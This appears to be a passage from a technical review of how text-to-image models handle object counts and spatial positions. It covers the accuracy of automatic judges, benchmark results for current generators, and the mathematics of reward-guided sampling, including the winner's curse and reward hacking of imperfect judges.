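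Some automatic judges disagreed with people about many individual pictures but still matched the human average almost exactly, because their wrong passes and wrong failures cancelled out. A tester who compared only averages would think these judges were reliable.

All 20 combinations also put the two generators closer together than people did, by 7.5 to 25.0 points. A constant error rate can cause this, since in the formula above it shrinks every difference between generators to 70% of its true size. But it can't reverse a ranking, and the audit also found reversals. When Li, Wang and colleagues added a third generator, Z-Image, all four sets of instructions they tried produced the opposite order from people's for Z-Image and FLUX.2-dev. The judges must have made different errors on different generators' pictures, which makes drift possible.

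For example, a judge that must always give a number can pass a picture in which people can't tell where one traffic light ends and the next begins. The annotator considered 87.8% of Qwen-Image-2512's traffic-light pictures countable but only 15.6% of FLUX.2-dev's. Soft-TIFA's counting questions don't let the VQA model reject a picture as uncountable either.

Larger commercial models had similar trouble on the objects chosen for a further check. On clover pictures that people could count, GPT-5.5 matched the human count only 59.9% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached a kappa of 0.43. The researchers chose some objects because they are hard, and they did the human labelling themselves, so these figures aren't typical error rates for easier objects such as apples. Still, even a stronger VQA model's counts need to be checked against people's.

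### Counting and positions in other comparisons

EvalMuse-40K, a dataset by Han and colleagues, allows a similar check on ordinary prompts. It has 40,000 images that 20 generators made from 2,000 prompts by real users and 2,000 synthetic ones. Three to six annotators judged each image and marked which elements of the prompt it showed.

Han and colleagues used these marks to test several methods on each kind of element. TIFA, VQ2 and PN-VQA all ask a VQA model questions, and the ranges below cover three of these models. PN-VQA asks every question twice, once proposing "yes" as the answer and once "no", and combines the two results. FGA-BLIP2 is a smaller model that Han and colleagues trained on their own annotations.

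| Method | Counting | Spatial relations | All elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIFA | 46.3–57.3% | 54.8–57.8% | 62.1–64.5% |
| VQ2 | 65.2–71.2% | 59.1–61.4% | 66.4–67.9% |
| PN-VQA | 59.0–66.0% | 59.8–63.7% | 66.1–68.2% |
| FGA-BLIP2 | 79.7% | 72.8% | 76.8% |

On counting elements, none of the methods without special training beats a program that always answers "no". Such a program would be right about 72% of the time, because the annotators' average mark for these elements was 0.283 on a scale from 0 to 1. This casts doubt on Han and colleagues' conclusion that counts are comparatively easy to check. Spatial relations had an average mark of 0.507, so always giving the same answer would be right about half the time, and the methods without special training do 4 to 13 points better. The counting results may be poor partly because each method used a single cut-off, chosen for all elements together,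 which is too lenient for a kind of element that is usually wrong.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 metrics with human scores on 2,400 images from T2I-CompBench++. The table gives rank correlations for some of these metrics. HPS, like ImageReward, was trained on people's choices between images, and DSG scores an image using questions based on a diagram of the prompt's objects and relations.

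| Metric | Numbers | Positions in the flat image | Positions in depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIFA | 0.526 | 0.311 | 0.195 |
| ImageReward | 0.484 | 0.394 | 0.401 |
| VQAScore | 0.473 | 0.533 | 0.339 |
| HPS | 0.471 | 0.410 | 0.416 |
| DSG | 0.469 | 0.328 | 0.427 |
| CLIPScore | 0.223 | 0.369 | 0.315 |

A different metric leads in each column, and TIFA, the best for numbers, is among the worst for positions in depth. ImageReward ranks second for numbers, but its scores may reflect how the pictures look rather than how many objects they contain. The images come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and methods built on them, which often miss a count by a wide margin, and pictures with such large errors may also look worse. Kasaei and colleagues also found that VQAScore, TIFA and similar metrics give many pictures scores close to 1. This makes it hard to separate good pictures from slightly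 better ones, which matters more as generators improve.

Detectors may still be useful for judging positions if the rule for interpreting their output improves. On a set of difficult images, *Why Settle for Mid* reports a correlation with human judgments of 0.241 for VISOR's comparison of box centres and 0.582 for its own probabilistic rule. *GenSpace* (2025) found that a specialised spatial program agreed with people better than general VQA models did, but some of that advantage may come from how the VQA scores were converted. Annotators sorted pictures into correct, partially correct and incorrect, while the VQA models gave scores from 0 to 100. Only 100 counted as "correct", so a model that gave a correct picture 95 would get no credit for agreeing.

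## How well do present models follow counts and positions?

Automatic scoring can be off by ten points or more, so the most reliable evidence about present models comes from tests in which people counted the objects or checked the images. In these tests, the best generators do well with small numbers of one kind of object and much worse with more than ten. Results for positions depend more on which test is used.

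### Small numbers

In their audit of counting judges, Li, Wang and colleagues also report how often three open image generators from 2025 produced the requested count. The prompts asked for two to six units of one kind, such as chairs or dresser drawers, and an annotator checked 1,140 images per generator. Qwen-Image-2512 was correct in 92.0% of images, Z-Image in 71.3% and FLUX.2-dev in 66.6%.

Traffic lights account for much of FLUX.2-dev's low score. When the prompt asked for separate traffic lights, the model often drew several sets of lights on one pole, and the annotator rejected most of those pictures. Traffic lights made up 180 of the 1,140 images. If the annotator rejected 84% of these, the same share as in the full collection, FLUX.2-dev was right on about 76–79% of the other images, which is above Z-Image's overall score.

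Longer prompts lead to more errors. On GenEval 2, people judged only about 70% of the counts correct for both Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Part of the gap from 92% may be due to the use of an earlier version of Qwen-Image.

Models look better when people rate them on a graded scale than when their counts must be exact. *SANEval* (2026) reports human scores for numbers of 0.868 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (also known as Nano Banana) and 0.894 for OpenAI's GPT Image 1. Its raters used a scale from 1 to 5, so a picture with one apple too many could still score highly.

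### Past ten objects

For *Same Layout, Different Count*, Yue and Vance (2026) paid people to count the objects in 3,088 generated pictures without showing them the prompts. The pictures came from five open models, and the prompts specified between 2 and 30 objects. When the prompt specified 12 to 30, even the best model produced the exact number in 21% of pictures.

A model with such low accuracy may ignore the number or follow it loosely. To find out which, Yue and Vance changed only the number and kept the object and the starting noise the same. Among pairs of pictures with different counts, they calculated how often the larger request had produced more objects. The score would be 100% if the model always followed the direction of the change and about 50% if it ignored the number.

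For comparison, they simulated an estimator that multiplies the requested count by a random factor. In the tighter version, a request for 20 objects gives between 15 and 27 about two thirds of the time.

| Model | Larger request gives more, 2–8 | Larger request gives more, 12–25 | Exactly right, 12–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 90% | 47% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium | 80% | 57% | 4% |
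| Stable Diffusion XL | 89% | 65% | 3% |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | 89% | 73% | 13% |
| Qwen-Image | 99% | 78% | 21% |
| Simulated loose estimator | 85–92% | 72–80% | 5–7% |

All five models follow small numbers. Above ten, only FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image do about as well as the loose estimator. Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium drew a median of 4.5 to 8.5 objects whether the prompt asked for twelve or twenty-five. Changing the requested number changed its count about as much as changing the seed did, and in no consistent direction.

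These figures come from 16 kinds of object with one seed each, so they are imprecise; the 95% interval for Qwen-Image runs from 65% to 90%. The scores also depend on the choice of objects. Stable Diffusion XL's score rose from 65% to 78% on objects that Yue and Vance had screened for appearing separately.

Average error can be as misleading as exact accuracy here. Yue and Vance calculate that a model that always drew sixteen objects would have a mean relative error of 0.27 on requests for more than ten. The two versions of the loose estimator, which do respond to the request, have errors of 0.25 and 0.38.

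The same problem affects tests with even larger numbers. Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026), in *NumBench*, tested counts from 1 to 100. In the simpler of their two scores, three detectors count the objects and the program averages their counts. An image's score is 1 minus the relative error, with a minimum of 0. The table compares FLUX.2-dev's scores with those of an imaginary generator that always draws sixteen objects, all of which the detectors find:

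| Requested | FLUX.2-dev, one kind of object | FLUX.2-dev, two kinds | Always sixteen, one kind (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 26–50 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 51–75 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 76–100 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

When prompts request more than 25 objects, FLUX.2-dev does no better than a generator that ignores the number. This doesn't prove that FLUX.2-dev ignores the number, because detectors miss objects in crowds. Half of the prompts also asked for flaws such as "blurry", "merged" or "cropped", which make the objects harder to count.

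People can't settle the question for the largest numbers either. In a check of 14,400 images, agreement among three annotators (Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters) fell from 0.82 for requests for up to 25 objects to 0.33 for requests for more than 75. NumBench also includes commercial systems, but its OpenAI images came from DALL-E 3 in early 2025, so they are weak evidence about OpenAI's current models.

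Wadhwa and colleagues propose one reason why errors grow with the number. Suppose a picture has room for $M$ separate objects, and the generator puts each of $n$ objects into one of these places at random. Objects in the same place merge. The probability that none merge, and the expected number of visible objects $R$, are

$$P(R=n) = \prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\Big(1-\frac{i}{M}\Big), \qquad E[R] = M\Big[1-\Big(1-\frac{1}{M}\Big)^n\Big]$$

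If objects are placed at random in 100 places, the chance that they all stay separate is 63% for ten objects and 13% for twenty. If the prompt asks for fifty, about 39 would be visible on average. An orderly arrangement should reduce these collisions, and prompts for a grid scored higher (0.45) than prompts for a scene (0.31) or a random arrangement (0.32).

But collisions can't be the whole explanation. In the collision model, a larger request always produces more visible objects on average, whereas the typical count from Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium hardly changed past twelve. Collisions also can't explain the common error of producing too many objects.

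### Positions

Results from human checks differ on whether positions are harder than counts. On GenEval 2, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got about 70% of both right, while Qwen-Image did worse on positions (60%) than on counts. In *SANEval*, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1 scored higher on positions (0.922 and 0.925) than on counts. The two tests use different prompts and scoring rules, so neither gives a general answer.

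A fairer comparison of counting and spatial relations would use the same raters and rule for both. *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 760 prompts that each test for one of 27 kinds of failure, would allow this. A copy hosted by Stanford's AIMS Lab includes human verdicts on images from 17 models, but its page lists no success rates for either skill.

Accuracy also depends on whether the prompt uses the viewer's directions or the object's own. Gu and colleagues found that accuracy for left, right, front and back was between 63.0% and 64.5% with the viewer's directions, but between 36.4% and 46.5% with the object's. For closed commercial models, the drop was over 40 points for left and right, compared with 30 for front and 24 for back. Their accuracy can fall further because they follow the viewer's directions better than other models do.

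Users ask for more than simple relations. *Everything in Its Place* (2026) tested 23 models using prompts that each came with ten questions, one per spatial skill, which a multimodal model answered from the generated pictures. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 61.7% right and GPT Image 1 got 60.5%. These overall scores can hide large differences between skills. GPT Image 1's results ranged from 30.2% to 82.2% across the ten skills, and its two lowest were both in the group that the benchmark calls spatial reasoning.

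*SpatialBench-UC* (Rostane, 2026) lets the checking program abstain when positions are borderline. The results must therefore include both the share of pictures the program judged and the share of those that passed. Without both, a generator whose objects are hard to detect could look better or worse than it is.

All of these tests describe positions in words, so they don't measure how well a model fills a requested box.

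### The newest models on very hard prompts

The most detailed results for the newest commercial generators come from *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026), which uses an automatic judge. It has 801 prompts that Hu, Bell and Zheng expected current models to fail. The quantity prompts ask for large numbers of objects, exact ratios, angles or instrument readings. The spatial prompts include perspective drawing and the unfolded faces of solid objects, which are much harder than "a dog to the left of a car".

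The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marks the evidence on the picture before answering. For a counting question, it draws a box around each object, checks whether the boxes fit and tries again if they don't. A script then counts the boxes. On 117 questions that needed such marks, the judge agreed with people 91.5% of the time, compared with 68.4% when it answered directly.

The table shows the percentage of prompts for which everything was right:

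| System | Quantity and precision | Spatial and 3D reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro (Google, 2025) | 17.1 | 11.2 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 (OpenAI, 2026) | 13.2 | 18.4 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro (ByteDance, 2026) | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google, 2026) | 6.8 | 8.1 |
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI, 2026) | 5.2 | 10.1 |
| Qwen-Image (Alibaba, 2025) | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| FLUX.2-dev (Black Forest Labs, 2025) | 1.4 | 5.6 |

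The 801 prompts cover nine skills, about 89 each, so a three-point lead on one skill is a difference of only two or three prompts. The judge also drops a prompt when it can't mark the objects reliably. This happens more often with weaker generators, so the models' scores don't all come from the same prompts.

These scores are low because the test contains only hard prompts. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), which uses a broader set of prompts, professional annotators scored GPT-Image-2 at 8.96 out of 10 for following the prompt and Nano Banana Pro at 8.65. Such averages are weak evidence about counting, since it is usually a small part of the test. In Liang, Li and colleagues' *WeGenBench* (2026), for example, questions about counting, colour, material, shape and size together make up 19% of the checklist.

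### What earlier tests found

GeckoNum, a 2024 benchmark by Kajić and colleagues, includes 1,386 prompts and 479,570 human annotations on 52,721 images from 12 models. When prompts asked for an exact number of objects from one to ten, DALL-E 3 was right 45.2% of the time, Midjourney v6 42.5% and Stable Diffusion 1.5 20.3%.

DALL-E 3's accuracy fell by 18 points from one object to two, by 9 from two to three and by 23 from three to four. These drops total 50 points, so its accuracy at four objects was at most 50%. Qwen-Image-2512 scored 92% on two to six units. Although it was tested on different objects, this suggests that the best models have improved a great deal at small numbers.

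The wording of a prompt also mattered. Ten of the 12 models did better with "three" than with "3", and nine did better with common nouns than with rare ones. Prompts with two numbers were harder than prompts with one, and adding a spatial relation made them harder still for every model except DALL-E 3. Many of these prompts describe scenes that photographs rarely show, such as coconuts to the left of burgers. GeckoNum doesn't compare them with ordinary scenes, so it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the scenes being unusual.

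Zero, vague quantities and fractions were even harder. When the prompt described the quantity of one kind of object, all 12 models did worst on "no", as in a watermelon with no seeds. When it compared two kinds, eight models did worst on "as many as". On fractions and broken objects, scores ranged from 41% to 51%, about what guessing would give. The newer counting tests described above start at one or two objects, so they don't show whether models have improved at drawing none.

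*Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help* (Guo, Huo and colleagues, March 2025) tested 15 models on object counts from 1 to 15, with five graduate students judging the pictures. Accuracy was roughly 60–80% for one to five objects, 10–30% for six to ten, and below 10% for eleven to fifteen in all but three models. Google's Imagen 3 had the highest average accuracy, 43%.

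The scoring rule was generous, because a prompt passed if any of its four pictures was right. If each picture is independently right with probability $p$, a prompt passes with probability $1-(1-p)^4$. A pass rate of 10% could then mean that as few as 2.6% of individual pictures were right.

The first half of the paper's title no longer holds for small numbers, given Qwen-Image-2512's results on single pictures. Progress on larger numbers has been slower. Qwen-Image gets 21% of requests for 12 to 30 objects right, which is clearly better than the paper's results, but about four out of five pictures are still wrong.

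### Planning before drawing

*Visual Enumeration Remains Challenging for Multimodal Generative AI* (2024) suggests that models may lack a sense of number, or may have one but fail to connect it to number words. It adds that a system could compensate by using external tools, without understanding numbers itself.

Yue and Vance provide some evidence on the second explanation. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium, they recovered the order of large numbers from the encoded prompt, and changing the number word affected the first steps of generation. The number information therefore reaches the generator, but neither amplifying it nor further training on counted pictures gave it a clear direction.

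Giving the model a layout worked much better. When Yue and Vance started the same model from a noisy picture of the requested objects in a grid, people counted the right number of objects in 59% of images, compared with 4% when the model had only the prompt. The model kept the number from the grid even when the prompt contradicted it, so the program that prepares the grid has to get the count right.

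Spatial control can also help keep two kinds of object apart. CountGen, a method designed for counting, did best in *NumBench* with one kind of object, but Bounded Attention, which controls where each subject goes, did best with two. With two kinds, Bounded Attention scored 0.67 for requested counts up to 25, compared with CountGen's 0.64.

In *SpatialGuard* (2026), one component plans the picture by turning the prompt into explicit positions, depth order and camera settings, and another draws the picture from that plan. The paper reports fewer reversed spatial relations, but three multimodal models judged the results, which is weaker evidence than human labels.

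A simpler approach is to have a language model rewrite the prompt. Guo and colleagues found that splitting a request for many objects into smaller groups generally didn't help. Later results depend on which model does the rewriting. In GenOlympiad, PromptEnhancer, a model built for this purpose, raised GPT-Image-2.5's quantity score from 13.2% to 16.7%, while the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol raised it to 24.3%. On spatial prompts, the score fell from 18.4% to 8.9% with PromptEnhancer and to 12.5% with GPT-5.6 Sol. A rewriter can work out a sum or list the objects, but the generator still has to put them in the right places.

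Hu, Bell and Zheng also had language models write a web page whose code draws the picture. GPT-6 Astra scored 40.8% on quantity and 26.7% on spatial prompts this way, well above every image generator in the test. Code can draw exactly 35 circles with a short loop, a step that image generators lack. However, the pictures were plainer, and on a scale from 0 to 10, GPT-4.1 rated the looks of Astra's pictures at 4.61 and GPT-Image-2.5's at 5.51.

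## How does a detector or counter steer sampling, and why does its own score run high?

To get ten apples without rewriting the prompt, one can use a counter's score as a reward during generation. Three common methods do this without retraining the model. Best-of-N generates N pictures and keeps the one with the highest reward. Gradient guidance repeatedly changes an unfinished picture in the direction that raises the reward. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) runs many unfinished pictures in parallel, copying those with high rewards and dropping those with low ones.

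### The reward-weighted distribution

Getting the highest possible reward isn't quite the aim, because the highest-scoring image may look like nothing the generator would normally draw. Yoon and colleagues therefore express the aim as a trade-off. Let $p_0$ be the original model's distribution over finished pictures for a prompt, $q$ the distribution after steering and $r(x)$ the reward for picture $x$. The objective is

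$$\max_q \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[r(x)] - \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_0)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(q(x)/p_0(x))$ over the steered pictures. It is zero when steering changes nothing and grows as the steered pictures become less typical of the original model. The number $\alpha$ sets how much reward a given amount of divergence must bring in. The solution is

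$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{\alpha}\right)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute $p^*$ into the objective, which becomes $\alpha \log Z - \alpha D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p^*)$. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best choice is $q = p^*$.

Suppose the prompt asks for ten apples, the counter makes no mistakes, and the reward is the negative smooth L1 loss from the section on large counts. The original model draws ten apples in 5% of its pictures, is off by one apple in 15%, and is off by four in 80%.

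| Error | Reward | Original model | Steered, α = 1 | Steered, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 30% | 71% |
| 1 | −0.5 | 15% | 55% | 29% |
| 4 | −3.5 | 80% | 15% | under 0.01% |

A smaller $\alpha$ gives more correct pictures but moves the distribution further from the original model's. In practice, no program can list all possible images and their probabilities, so samplers only approximate it.

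### Selecting finished pictures, or following the gradient

Best-of-N works even with whole-number counts, but it needs many draws when correct pictures are rare. If 5% of pictures have ten apples, sixteen candidates include at least one such picture 56% of the time. If only one picture in 1,000 is correct, the chance falls to 1.6%.

Gradient guidance acts earlier, while the picture is still noisy. A counter can't do much with noise, so the program first estimates the finished picture. The denoising network's output supplies this estimate through Tweedie's formula, which gives the average of all the finished pictures that could lead to the current noisy state $x_t$. Call this estimate $\hat{x}_0(x_t)$. The program then takes a normal denoising step with an added push:

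$$x_{t-1} = \mu(x_t) + \lambda\,\nabla r(\hat{x}_0(x_t)) + \sigma_t\,\epsilon$$

Here $\mu(x_t)$ is where the original model would move the picture on average, $\epsilon$ is fresh random noise, $\sigma_t$ is its amount, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the program follows $\nabla r$, the gradient of the reward with respect to the noisy picture.

A detector can supply a gradient too, because the coordinates of its boxes change smoothly with the picture. If the dog's box partly overlaps the requested one, following the gradient of the IoU increases the overlap. If the boxes don't touch, the IoU is zero and stays zero after any small move, so the gradient gives no direction.

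Reward gradients can lower image quality, which Hwang and colleagues attribute to their effect on the noise. Without guidance, the difference between $x_{t-1}$ and $\mu(x_t)$ is purely random, as the network's training assumes. The reward gradient adds a structured pattern to this difference. The pattern grows with guidance strength and can build up over many steps.

### One step of sequential Monte Carlo

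SMC combines selection with denoising. It starts with a number of noisy candidates, usually called particles, and repeats the same procedure at each step. The program denoises each candidate a little, with or without a gradient push, then estimates the finished picture and scores the estimate. It then gives the candidate a weight, which is its previous weight multiplied by

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r(\hat{x}_0(x_{t-1})) - r(\hat{x}_0(x_t))}{\alpha}\right)\times\frac{p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}{m(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}$$

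The exponential term gives more weight to candidates whose estimated score has improved. The fraction compares how likely the step was under the original model ($p$) and under the procedure actually used ($m$). It equals 1 unless a gradient push is used, in which case it lowers the weight of steps that the original model would rarely have taken.

Suppose the prompt asks for 60 blueberries, $\alpha$ is 1, and there are four candidates with no gradient push. Before the step, each candidate had a weight of 1 and an estimated count of 56, which gave a reward of −3.5.

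| Candidate | New estimated count | New reward | Weight | Share of total weight | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59 | −0.5 | 20.1 | 70% | 2.8 |
| B | 58 | −1.5 | 7.4 | 26% | 1.0 |
| C | 56 | −3.5 | 1.0 | 4% | 0.1 |
| D | 53 | −6.5 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 0.01 |

The program now draws four new candidates at random in proportion to these weights. It will probably keep two or three copies of A and one of B, and then reset all weights to 1. To preserve variety, it resamples only when a few candidates hold most of the weight, which is usually measured by the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$. Here it is 1.8, so the four candidates are equivalent to fewer than two equally weighted ones.

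The copies of A separate at the next step because each receives different random noise. Flow models normally add no noise after the start, so the copies would stay identical. Kim and colleagues therefore convert the flow into a random process with the same distribution of pictures at every noise level.

With infinitely many candidates, SMC would sample the reward-weighted distribution, provided the steps meet certain conditions. Real runs use a few dozen candidates, and the early reward estimates can be poor. If the noise could still turn into many different arrangements of apples, the average of those arrangements is blurry, and a counter trained on photographs may score it inaccurately.

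### Why some methods search for good noise first

SMC can copy a promising candidate but can't easily create one. If one starting noise in 1,000 leads to the requested layout, there is about a 4% chance that at least one of 40 candidates starts from such a noise. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (Oh, Kim and Lee, 2026) shows that the number of candidates needed grows roughly in proportion to how rare these noises are.

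Later steps can't make up for a bad start. In SMC the gradient push is usually proportional to $\sigma_t^2$, which shrinks towards zero as the picture nears completion. By then, moving the dog to the other side of the car would mean passing through pictures that are neither one arrangement nor the other. Yoon and colleagues therefore use half of their compute to find good starting noise. This is practical with recent models that generate pictures in a few steps, because their estimates are fairly clear even at the start.

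Their method, Ψ-Sampler, changes a starting noise $x$ repeatedly. Each proposed replacement is

$$x' = \rho x + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\left(z + \frac{\sqrt{s}}{2}\,\frac{\nabla r(\hat{x}_0(x))}{\alpha}\right)$$

where $z$ is fresh noise, $s$ is the step size and $\rho = (1-s/4)/(1+s/4)$. With $s = 0.5$, the proposal combines 0.78 times the old noise with 0.63 times the new noise plus the push. The squares of these factors add up to 1, so without the push the result would be ordinary starting noise. The program then accepts or rejects the proposal by a rule that favours higher rewards and corrects for the push. It discards the early part of the sequence, takes noises at regular intervals from the rest and passes them to SMC.

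Ψ-Sampler's unusual formula lets it take larger steps when changing the starting noise for the generator FLUX, which consists of 65,536 numbers. With that many numbers, a program using a standard gradient-based proposal would reject almost every change unless the steps were tiny.

The search can still get stuck. If a layout has four boxes and the image from the current noise matches two of them, correcting the others may require passing through a noise whose image matches none, which the program will usually reject. PATHS, the method of Oh and colleagues, runs several searches at different "temperatures", such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, and divides each search's reward by its temperature. A hot search accepts bad changes more readily, so it explores widely but doesn't stay on a good noise. The coldest search uses the full reward and refines the noise it already has.

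Every few steps, neighbouring searches may swap noises. They always swap if the hotter search has the noise with the higher reward. Otherwise, the probability of a swap falls as the difference in reward grows. For example, at temperatures 1 and 2, a hot noise whose reward is lower by $2\alpha$ moves to the cold search with probability $e^{-1}$, or 37%. SMC then starts from noises taken from the coldest search.

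### Why the winning score is too high

The search for noise and the later selection both use the judge's score, which contains some error. Suppose each candidate's score $S$ is its quality $Q$ plus an error $E$, where $Q$ and $E$ are independent and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their variances add, so the standard deviation of $S$ is $\sqrt{1+1} \approx 1.41$.

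The highest of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average. The winning score therefore averages $1.41 \times 2.51 = 3.55$. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation, so for any given score the expected quality is

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S=s] = \frac{\text{Var}(Q)}{\text{Var}(Q)+\text{Var}(E)}\,s = \frac{s}{2}$$

The winner's expected quality is therefore 1.77. A random candidate would average 0 on both quality and score, so half of the winner's apparent gain is error. This happens even though nobody attacked the judge and its errors average zero over all the candidates, because the picture with the highest score tends to be both good and overrated by chance.

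Statisticians call this the winner's curse. As Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, put it, the observed performance of the winner is biased upwards. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a general formula for the size of the bias when the errors are normal and average zero. If $h^2$ is the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the scores and $\kappa_N$ the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws, the winner's score is too high by

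$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_N$$

In the example this is $0.5 \times 1.41 \times 2.51 = 1.77$. Breeders use the same arithmetic to predict how much of the selected animals' advantage will appear in the offspring.

A less accurate judge can report a higher winning score for a worse picture. With the same 100 candidates:

| Standard deviation of the error | Winning score | Quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
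| 0.5 | 2.80 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 5.61 | 1.12 |

So a large rise in the seen reward isn't by itself a sign of good steering.

A similar gap appears with counting rewards, even though counts are whole numbers and the reward can't exceed zero. Suppose a generator draws exactly ten apples in 20% of its pictures. The counter returns ten for 90% of those pictures and, by mistake, for 10% of the others. The program keeps a picture for which the counter returned ten if it finds one, and otherwise keeps a random picture.

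| Candidates | Chosen picture has a count of ten | Chosen picture really has ten apples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 20% |
| 4 | 70% | 49% |
| 16 | 99% | 69% |

More candidates won't raise the last figure above 69%, because the program can't distinguish pictures that contain ten objects from those it has miscounted as ten.

A held-out judge's score avoids this inflation only if its errors are independent of the seen judge's errors. In the normal example with a standard deviation of 1, the winner's held-out score would then average 1.77. If the two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would average 2.66, so half of the inflation would remain. T2ICount and CountGD could have correlated errors because both were trained on FSC-147.

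### When a few errors are enormous

If errors are normally distributed, taking more candidates keeps improving quality, though more and more slowly. That changes when the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are more common than a normal distribution allows. Suppose the judge from the normal example has a fault that gives one picture in 1,000 a score of 20 regardless of its quality.

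| Candidates | Average winning score | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 5.1 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 14.3 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 0.00 |

As the number of candidates grows, the winner's score keeps rising, but beyond some point its quality falls until it is no better than a random picture. A tester who stopped at 100 candidates would have seen quality only improve.

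Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out how the average quality of the top-scoring candidates depends on the distribution of scoring errors, when quality has an upper limit and the errors are independent of it. If the errors are normally distributed, each additional unit of error is rarer by a growing factor, so a very high score is more likely to reflect high quality, and the winners approach the best possible quality. With Laplace errors, each additional unit is rarer by the same factor, and the winners' quality levels off above the average. With heavier tails, such as those of Student's t-distribution, one more unit of an already huge error is hardly any rarer. An extreme score is then almost no evidence of quality, so the winners' average quality returns to that of a random candidate.

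In simulations with up to 512 candidates, Gui and colleagues found that quality rose and then fell, as predicted, for t-distributions with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom (fewer degrees mean heavier tails). With 30 degrees, quality was still rising at 512 candidates, although the theory predicts an eventual fall.

Even normally distributed errors can make best-of-N do worse than picking at random if they are larger for bad pictures. The highest scores then come mostly from bad pictures whose scores are much too high. This could happen with a counter that is reliable for well-separated apples but erratic for merged and half-formed ones. The usual accuracy figures may not reveal the problem. In one of the simulations where best-of-N failed, the judge still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

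Gui and colleagues also tested reward models for text, where a program can check whether the answer is right. In public data covering several subjects, failures of this kind were rare and occurred only in code generation. In a separate experiment with 256 answers to each mathematics problem, one reward model saw the answer without the question. Its accuracy peaked with 4 candidates and was 6 percentage points lower with 256. These tests give little evidence about how often image judges fail, but they show that the problem also occurs outside simulations.

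Count and layout rewards have the advantage of an upper limit, 0 for the count reward and 1 for mIoU, so no picture can get a runaway score of 20. They typically fail as in the apple example, where a wrong picture gets the same perfect score as a right one.

### What gradients add

Best-of-N can exploit only detector errors that occur in images the generator would produce anyway. A gradient can also be used to change the image itself, which may lead to images that the generator would almost never produce and for which the detector had no training examples.

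Changes too small for a person to notice can add up to a large change in a detector's score if they all push it in the same direction. Suppose a picture consists of 65,536 numbers, and raising or lowering any one of them by 0.01 changes the score by 0.00001. If every change raises the score, the total gain is about 0.66. If the directions are random, most effects cancel and the typical change is only 0.0026, or 256 times smaller. Real detectors aren't this simple, but *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) compares reward hacking to adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to an image greatly alter a classifier's output.

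High average accuracy does little to keep a detector's score from running high. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a prediction model that is accurate and calibrated on average but badly wrong about the option it ranks highest. That option lies where data are sparse, so the error there barely affects the average. A detector may likewise be right about nearly all photographs but wrong about the unusual images its gradient steers sampling toward.

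A gradient may instead turn a half-formed apple into a complete one. Whether the result is a real apple or a false one depends on which change raises the score faster and which the generator allows. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a hypothesis from earlier work that training methods with access to reward gradients are more prone to hacking.

Gradient guidance can also overshoot when the reward contains no errors at all. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, compare the exact reward-weighted distribution with what common guidance methods produce. These methods estimate the future reward from very few possible finished pictures, often one. Take a model whose output is a single number with mean 0 and variance 1, a reward of $-(x-3)^2$ and $\alpha = 1$:

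| | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 1 |
| Exact reward-weighted distribution | 2.00 | 0.33 |
| Guidance with one estimate per step | 3.23 | 0.14 |

The guided outputs go past the best value, 3, and vary much less than they should. Using more estimates per step corrects this only slowly. Dandapanthula and Boffi call this effect reward hacking, but it doesn't fit the definition used here because the judge makes no errors. The effect does explain how steered pictures can lose variety and realism even with a perfect counter.

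The same analysis shows why best-of-N helps when combined with gradients. A gradient acts locally, so it improves a picture within its current arrangement but can't move it to a distant, better one. In the simplest case analyzed, half of all guided runs end in the right group of pictures, so choosing the best of $n$ runs raises the chance of success to $1-2^{-n}$, or about 94% for four runs.

### What the divergence term limits

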